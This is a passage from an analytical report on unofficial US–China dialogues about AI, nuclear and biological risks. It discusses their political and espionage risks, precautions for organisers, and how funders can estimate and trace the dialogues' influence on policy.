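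American delegates also have to consider the Logan Act, a 1799 law that bans some unauthorised negotiations with foreign governments. Explaining why Congress would oppose a treaty is safer than offering terms for one. Prosecutors have hardly ever used the law, but an accusation could still embarrass a dialogue's members and make officials reluctant to meet them.

Another complaint is that China uses talks to buy time. According to Roberts, Yao and colleagues, a Pentagon agency spent about $5 million over 15 years on semi-official nuclear talks with China. These were meant to lead to official talks, which Beijing kept refusing. Santoro writes that the seniority and quality of the Chinese participants fell sharply from 2018, and that evidence of a major Chinese nuclear build-up appeared during the pandemic.

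Roberts and colleagues write that the Pentagon's support ended in 2019. The Cipher Brief's *What the Chinese Think They Know About US Nuclear Strategy* says it ended in March 2020 and adds that the Trump administration was frustrated by China's refusal to join three-way arms control talks with Russia.

This sequence of events fits the accusation, but the talks gave China time only if the United States held back something it would otherwise have done, and there is no public evidence that it did. The drop in seniority was also a useful sign, before the build-up became widely known, that Beijing was losing interest. Santoro himself says it is unclear whether the meetings helped bring official talks closer or were just a talking shop.

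Unofficial talks can also make it easier to accept the lack of official ones. In July 2026, American and Chinese experts met to discuss nuclear security at a centre outside Beijing that their governments had opened together ten years earlier. NTI (2026), one of the hosts, said that strategic competition had "derailed official engagement" on the subject. The meeting maintained some contact, but either government could cite it as cooperation without sending an official. For this reason, Santoro wants unofficial dialogues to lead to official talks.

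### What critics in each country fear

Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, has criticised engagement with China in general. In testimony to a House committee published by FDD (2023), a Washington think tank, he said Americans had fooled themselves by hoping that trading more with China, sharing technology and training its officials, scientists and officers might lead its leaders to see the world as Americans do. China Heritage's *Xi Jinping’s Empire of Tedium* records that he called the Chinese party-state "the Harry Houdini of Marxist-Leninist regimes", whose trick worked, in his view, because the audience wanted to believe it.

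Guest and Williams note that American policymakers sometimes complain that the United States has to make concessions just to get China to attend.

A dialogue about AI accidents doesn't depend on China becoming more liberal, so Pottinger's criticism of engagement doesn't automatically apply to it. But his point about the audience still applies. Even Ku, who thinks Joske overstates the effect of Chinese deception, agrees that Americans took "peaceful rise" too seriously because it suited them.

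Chinese officials also have reasons to be wary. According to China Leadership Monitor, China created the Ministry of State Security (MSS) in 1983 partly because opening the country to foreigners increased the risk of infiltration. From this point of view, Soros was the one running an influence operation, because he wanted to encourage independent groups in China as he had in communist Eastern Europe.

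Chinese officials also worry about who sets the terms of international debate. Ohlberg (2023) quotes a 2015 speech in which Xi Jinping said that "if you have no voice, you will suffer being scolded", and compared this with being beaten for being backward and going hungry for being poor. An official who thinks this way might see an American-drafted glossary or safety standard as another attempt to make China follow foreign rules.

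A Founders Pledge report gives some evidence to officials who suspect that Track 2 dialogues are a form of foreign influence. It calls the dialogues, on some levels, "multi-pronged advocacy". The charity wants to prevent catastrophes and publishes its reasoning, but a Chinese security officer could fairly conclude that foreigners are paying for meetings to change what his government does.

### What organisers can do

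Most of the precautions that Founders Pledge recommends are cheap, and organisers can take them without government help. Each deals with a different problem.

Before a dialogue, organisers can warn delegates that the people they meet may have several jobs and may report everything. This should prevent careless talk and make delegates suspicious of unexpected business offers. But delegates still won't know which person is the intelligence officer, and if the warning frightens them too much, they will stop having the private conversations they came for. Joske recommends starting with organisations that the Party controls, rather than suspecting people because they are Chinese. Organisers could do this by researching the partner institute before they accept an invitation.

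In a debriefing after the dialogue, delegates can compare notes while their memories are fresh and separate what someone said from what they took it to mean. In the Taiwan case, a colleague might have noticed that the Chinese answer avoided the question. But a debriefing works badly if everyone wants to believe the same thing, as many Americans did about "peaceful rise". Including a sceptic who did not attend the dialogue might help.

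**Cross-checking between dialogues.** If a Chinese delegation says one thing to Brookings and another to NTI, the organizers should compare notes and find out why. Comparing notes can also expose a phrase that appears in several meetings at once, which may be a sign of a coordinated campaign. Founders Pledge found coordination between dialogues "ad-hoc and highly limited" before it helped set up the National Academy of Sciences forum. Cross-checking can't expose a false claim that every delegation repeats consistently, and delegates may say less if they know their remarks will be shared with other groups.

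Demanding evidence is the best defence against boasts. A delegate who claims a model can do something remarkable can offer a published test or a demonstration, and organisers can tell officials if the delegate offers neither. Such demands are less useful for promises about the future, because nobody can produce evidence of what China would do if it were losing a war. A government can also stage a demonstration or show only its best results.

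Organisers can keep subjects such as unpublished model capabilities off the agenda, which reduces the risk of leaks in formal sessions but does little to prevent them in informal conversations. Guest and Williams recommend safer topics but deliberately leave out the danger that attending a meeting makes people easier targets for espionage. A long list of forbidden topics may also exclude the subjects on which the two governments most need to understand each other.

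**Keeping governments informed.** If officials know what a delegation plans to discuss, they can warn it away from a sensitive negotiation and correct a false impression before it spreads. Keeping officials informed is the main protection against mixed messages, and it makes trouble under the Logan Act less likely. But the closer a delegation is to its government, the more reason the other side has to treat its members as envoys. Delegates therefore need to tell their counterparts when they are giving only their own opinion, both in formal sessions and at dinner.

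## How can a funder tell whether a dialogue is worth its cost?

A funder can find out whether influential people attended a dialogue and briefed officials, and whether a distinctive idea from the meeting later appeared in policy, but it can't observe whether the dialogue prevented a disaster. Few outsiders have studied unofficial talks in this way. Those few have usually found that the talks led to better information or maintained contacts, and have seldom traced a major policy change to them.

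### The leverage argument

A session usually costs $100,000 to $300,000, mostly for hotels, conference rooms and briefings before and after the meeting, according to Founders Pledge. The governments that organisers hope to influence have vast defence budgets and can make laws, so a session that improved even one important decision could do far more good than the donor could by spending the money directly.

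Founders Pledge's favourite precedents include the grants that helped lead to the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons. It also thinks dialogues compare well with research papers, roundtables and opinion articles, which are less direct ways of trying to reach the same officials. However, it gives no cost figures for those alternatives.

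Influencing how a government spends a large budget is valuable, but the budget's size doesn't make that any easier. Arms companies, allied governments and other lobbies want to influence the same decisions, and many of them can spend more than a charity.

### Why breaking even is too easy

Suppose a $2 million dialogue programme might help avert a disaster that would cost $100 billion. It pays for itself if it lowers the probability of the disaster by 1 in 50,000:

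$2 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.00002

Nobody could tell whether the programme had achieved this, even though it sounds easy. If the chance of the disaster was 1%, the programme would have to reduce it to 0.998%. To detect that difference reliably, researchers would need to compare nearly 400 million worlds with the programme to as many without it.

The programme could also do harm, for example if a delegate leaks something that speeds up an arms race or brings home a false reassurance. If it is as likely to cause the disaster as to prevent it, the donor has spent $2 million for nothing. No one can measure either of these small probabilities well enough to say which is larger.

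The calculation also becomes less useful as the assumed disaster gets worse. For a $10 trillion pandemic, the programme would need to lower the probability by only 1 in 5 million. Almost any project with a plausible story would pass that test, including many competing for the same money.

### Which link can a funder improve?

It is more useful to estimate each step between the meeting and a government decision. The odds below are only illustrative, and each assumes that the previous step has succeeded:

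- The right people attend: 0.5
- They brief officials: 0.5
- The message reaches decision-makers: 0.2
- It changes a decision: 0.05

Multiplying these gives a 1 in 400 chance that the programme changes a decision. For the programme to break even, that decision would have to lower the probability of the $100 billion disaster by 0.8 percentage points. This is a much more demanding test than 1 in 50,000, but experts can at least argue about whether, for example, a rule on screening DNA orders could plausibly make that much difference.

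| Improvement | Chance of changing a decision |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 400 |
| Better choice of delegates (0.5 to 0.7) | 1 in 286 |
| Briefings almost guaranteed (0.5 to 0.95) | 1 in 211 |
| Better access to decision-makers (0.2 to 0.3) | 1 in 267 |
| Leaders already looking for such an idea (0.05 to 0.25) | 1 in 80 |

The briefing is the step a funder can improve most, because it can pay for briefings and make them a condition of the grant. Founders Pledge did this in 2025 with its $50,000 Brookings–Hoover grant, which was less than a session usually costs. A funder can also choose subjects on which leaders seem to be looking for ideas, though it can't make them want one.

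These improvements are easier to make in Washington than in Beijing, where an American donor can't arrange or check the briefings. If both governments have to act, a plan that covers only Washington is incomplete. Suppose the same meeting starts a chain in each capital, each with the original odds. If the two governments decide independently, the chance that both change a decision is 1 in 80,000. The true chance could be much higher, because one government's move may encourage the other.

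### How to trace an idea into policy

Process tracing checks whether one event caused another by looking for evidence of each step between them. The investigator also works out what other explanations would predict and looks for evidence that could favor one explanation over another. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *2022 HD Roundtable Outcome Statement* (2022) reports that mediators at the meeting considered the method suitable for peacemaking.

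If a Track 2 group proposes that each government report a serious AI incident within six hours, and the two governments later adopt that deadline, a funder could apply four tests to the group's claim that it influenced them.

| Test | Good evidence | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Dated documents | The group's draft is older than any official one | An official may have asked the group to try out the idea |
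| Officials' testimony | The person who wrote the rule says where the deadline came from | The official may be polite or misremember |
| Wording | The rule repeats an unusual phrase or number | Both texts may copy an older source |
| Rival explanation | Government drafts had no deadline until the group's briefing | Another adviser may have suggested it at the same time |

The more unusual the detail, the more it shows. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 10% chance that the group influenced the rule. A six-hour deadline might appear 40% of the time if it did and 2% of the time if it didn't. Finding one should then raise the funder's estimate to 69%:

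(0.10 × 0.40) ÷ (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 0.69

A rule that only told governments to "communicate" about serious incidents, like the incident channel the two governments announced in September 2026, would barely change the estimate.

A group that makes many proposals will probably see some adopted even if it had no influence. If governments had an independent 5% chance of adopting each of 40 recommendations anyway, there is an 87% chance that they would adopt at least one. A funder should therefore ask for the full list of recommendations, including those that governments ignored.

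*Bridging Divides* (Allen, Badr and colleagues, 2013), a report written at Princeton, makes this kind of comparison between proposals from US–Iran Track 2 talks and the interim nuclear agreement of November 2013. One proposal from earlier that year would have limited Iran's uranium enrichment to between 3.5% and 5%, and the agreement set the limit at 5%. The proposals also included a trial period, and the agreement had a renewable six-month first stage. Some of the negotiators, including Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, had taken part in the unofficial talks.

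This is stronger evidence than a similar subject and convenient timing, because it includes specific terms and people who could have carried them into the official talks. But the comparison leaves out what official negotiators had already offered each other, so it can't show that the terms came from Track 2. It does include a proposal that the interim agreement did not adopt, a 2008 plan to allow nuclear fuel work in Iran only under a multilateral arrangement.

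The Brookings–Tsinghua glossary of AI terms could provide a similar test. It came out in August 2024, and the teams updated it in January 2026, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. A funder could search later official documents for its wording. But the teams worked from definitions their own governments had already published, so an American rule that matched an American definition would not show that the glossary had any influence. A Chinese rule that adopted a distinction previously found only on the American side would be more informative. The 2024 promise on human control of nuclear weapons fails the rival-explanation test on the American side, because it was already US policy.

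### What outside evaluators have found

The largest evaluation covers nuclear policy. The MacArthur Foundation, an American funder, hired the consultancy ORS Impact to assess a programme that made 228 grants worth $100.8 million between October 2014 and June 2020. The grants paid for policy research, training, and Track 2 and Track 1.5 dialogues. *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews, surveys, group discussions and grant reports, while other teams analysed debates and legislation in Congress.

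They found that the dialogues had helped keep communication open while several nuclear agreements were collapsing. They called this progress "palliative", meaning it softened a decline without reversing it. They saw no clear path from these results to the stable system of nuclear agreements that the foundation wanted by 2025, and found it hard to connect the dialogues to the number of weapons or nuclear-armed states.

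The programme had some policy successes elsewhere. The evaluators linked grantees' work to four decisions or plans about nuclear materials in the United States, Japan and Finland, including the closure of a plutonium facility in South Carolina. Officials were already considering the question when these successes came, which fits the history of Pugwash.

Gienapp and colleagues did not treat the lack of larger results as proof that the strategy was wrong, because the political climate was bad and their data may have missed some effects. The MacArthur Foundation's board considered the evaluation, among other things, when it reviewed the strategy. After that review, in late 2020, the foundation decided to end its nuclear programme earlier than planned, according to its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024).

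For *Why Do We Do Track Two?*, Lennon (2006) conducted 67 interviews to find out whether three dialogue networks, two on Asian security and one on Russia, had changed American policy on the spread of nuclear weapons or the perceptions behind it. He concluded that the dialogues gave officials and experts better information and helped them understand the interests behind official talking points. Senior policymakers would rarely attend, but a one-page summary or a personal briefing could still help them.

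Lennon also found that a varied membership produces better information but makes it harder to agree on recommendations. A funder that demands a joint policy proposal from every meeting may therefore get a less informative dialogue. Lennon suggested leaving recommendations to smaller groups drawn from the network. His study covers only effects in the United States, and the networks' founders helped him with the research, so it is less independent than an outside audit.

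Other evidence is less encouraging. NK News' *Millions spent, but what has Track II with N. Korea achieved?* found that unofficial and semi-official talks with North Korea had cost more than $5 million since 2009, and that participants struggled to name successes. This was a journalistic investigation, and some successes may be secret, but $5 million is a lot to spend on talks that their own participants find hard to defend.

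Researchers know more about how ideas from dialogues reach governments than about how often they do. In *Track 2 Dialogues*, a review for the United States Institute of Peace, Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar (2023) found that most studies of policy transfer look at a single case. Paffenholz and Hashem (2023), in *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking*, looked for such transfers in the wars in Yemen and Syria. *Oslo and Its Aftermath* started from an inventory of 79 Israeli–Palestinian projects between 1992 and 2004, which is a better way to avoid studying only famous successes, but it relied heavily on interviews with the organisers.

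There seems to be no published independent evaluation of the main US–China dialogues on AI or biosecurity. Founders Pledge calls its support for INHR one of the "most cost-effective approaches" to shaping international conversations about extreme AI and biological risks, but its impact report contains no calculation or outside assessment to support that claim.

### Do Founders Pledge's criteria pick better dialogues?

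Founders Pledge looks for an important issue, an organiser who can attract influential people, a plan for policy transfer, and some connection to government. It rejects the view that any meeting between rivals is worth paying for. These criteria are sensible and match the first three links in the chain. A funder can check a guest list and a briefing plan before it spends anything, but judging whether an organiser has influential contacts takes many conversations with people who know the field.

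The criteria include less about the last link, whether a government is ready to act. David Capie's research on Southeast Asia, as described by Fisher and colleagues, suggests that ideas are most likely to reach policy in times of change, when decision-makers need new ones. Cuhadar compared four Israeli–Palestinian dialogues and found that transfer worked badly when ideas reached only one side or when leaders did not want to push for them. Founders Pledge's examples of policy transfer include trips to Washington, so it should also ask who will take the ideas to Beijing and why officials there would want them now.

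Links to government also have a drawback. Fisher and colleagues describe an "autonomy dilemma", identified by Herman Kraft, in which participants close to officials have better information and more influence but become less willing to think critically. A delegation of recent officials may easily reach their old colleagues but tell them little they don't already believe. Funders could reduce this problem by including a few technical experts who have never worked for the government and don't hope to.

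Founders Pledge has also paid for coordination between dialogues through the Conclave, a National Academy of Sciences forum. Founders Pledge's *The National Academies’ Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks* explains that organisers had invited the same leading Chinese AI experts to several meetings on similar topics while neglecting other subjects. Funders are due to attend the Conclave along with organisers and officials.

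The $429,000 grant could be good value. It would pay for itself if it replaced two or three redundant sessions, and officials can hear from several dialogues at once. But some duplication is useful for cross-checking, and organisers may be reluctant to admit a failure in front of their funders. Founders Pledge says many of the dialogues have been "highly effective" without saying how it knows, so it would be worth using some of the Conclave's time to compare failures.

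### Paying for results without encouraging exaggeration

Secrecy makes dialogues harder to evaluate. People may not talk freely if an evaluator sits in on a session, and the mediators who met in 2022 accepted that evaluating a project while it is under way may not suit confidential talks. They thought independent checks of the results could still make organisers' reports more objective.

An evaluator could promise confidentiality, interview the officials who received briefings, and publish only general findings. Organisers could also give the evaluator a dated list of their proposals after each meeting, so that they couldn't later single out the one that governments happened to adopt. The evaluator would still have little access to Chinese officials, so a favourable report would mostly describe effects on the US government.

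Allen and colleagues urged funders to require outside evaluators and reserve part of each budget for them. Reserving 5% of a $200,000 session's budget would provide $10,000, enough for some interviews but not for a long investigation. Pooling the money from several sessions and evaluating them together would make more sense. Dialogue organisations sometimes commission outside evaluations. CMI, a Finnish peace foundation, hired an independent consultant to assess one of its programmes midway through (Wadley 2024).

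Organisers often object that every dialogue is different. *Best Practices in the Measurement and Evaluation of Track Two Dialogues* accepts that this makes a standard test difficult and proposes a model for following one dialogue over time instead. A funder could record what delegates believed about the other side before the first meeting and check a year later whether those beliefs had become more accurate. The funder should not count warmer feelings alone as success.

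Some funders have started to ask applicants what their work will change. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026), issued for a group of nuclear funders that includes Founders Pledge, required applicants to name the people they wanted to influence, describe the change they expected and provide a timeline. The group said it does not usually prioritise meetings without an explanation of how they will produce measurable changes in policy, practice or coordination. These requirements should weed out vague proposals, but they also reward applicants who promise more than a dialogue can deliver.

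Founders Pledge has not resolved how a funder can commit money for several years and still hold organisers to account. One-year grants, like those the Packard Foundation has made for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, give a funder regular chances to stop funding, but trust between delegates may take longer than a year to build. A three-year grant with a review after each year would be a reasonable compromise.

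The conditions should cover what organisers control. A funder could release the second year's money if delegates of the agreed rank attended, the organisers briefed named offices within a month, and the briefing included unwelcome news as well as good. If the full payment depended on a new law or treaty, organisers would be tempted to choose easy subjects and claim credit for decisions that governments had already made. Such a condition would also add to Chinese suspicions of foreign influence.

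A funder also needs to decide in advance when to stop. If the Chinese side sends less senior people each year, or officials in Washington can't remember anything useful from three successive briefings, the money would probably do more good elsewhere. It might be worth paying a little to keep the contacts for use in a crisis, but the funder should then judge the dialogue as insurance and check occasionally that the contacts still answer messages.
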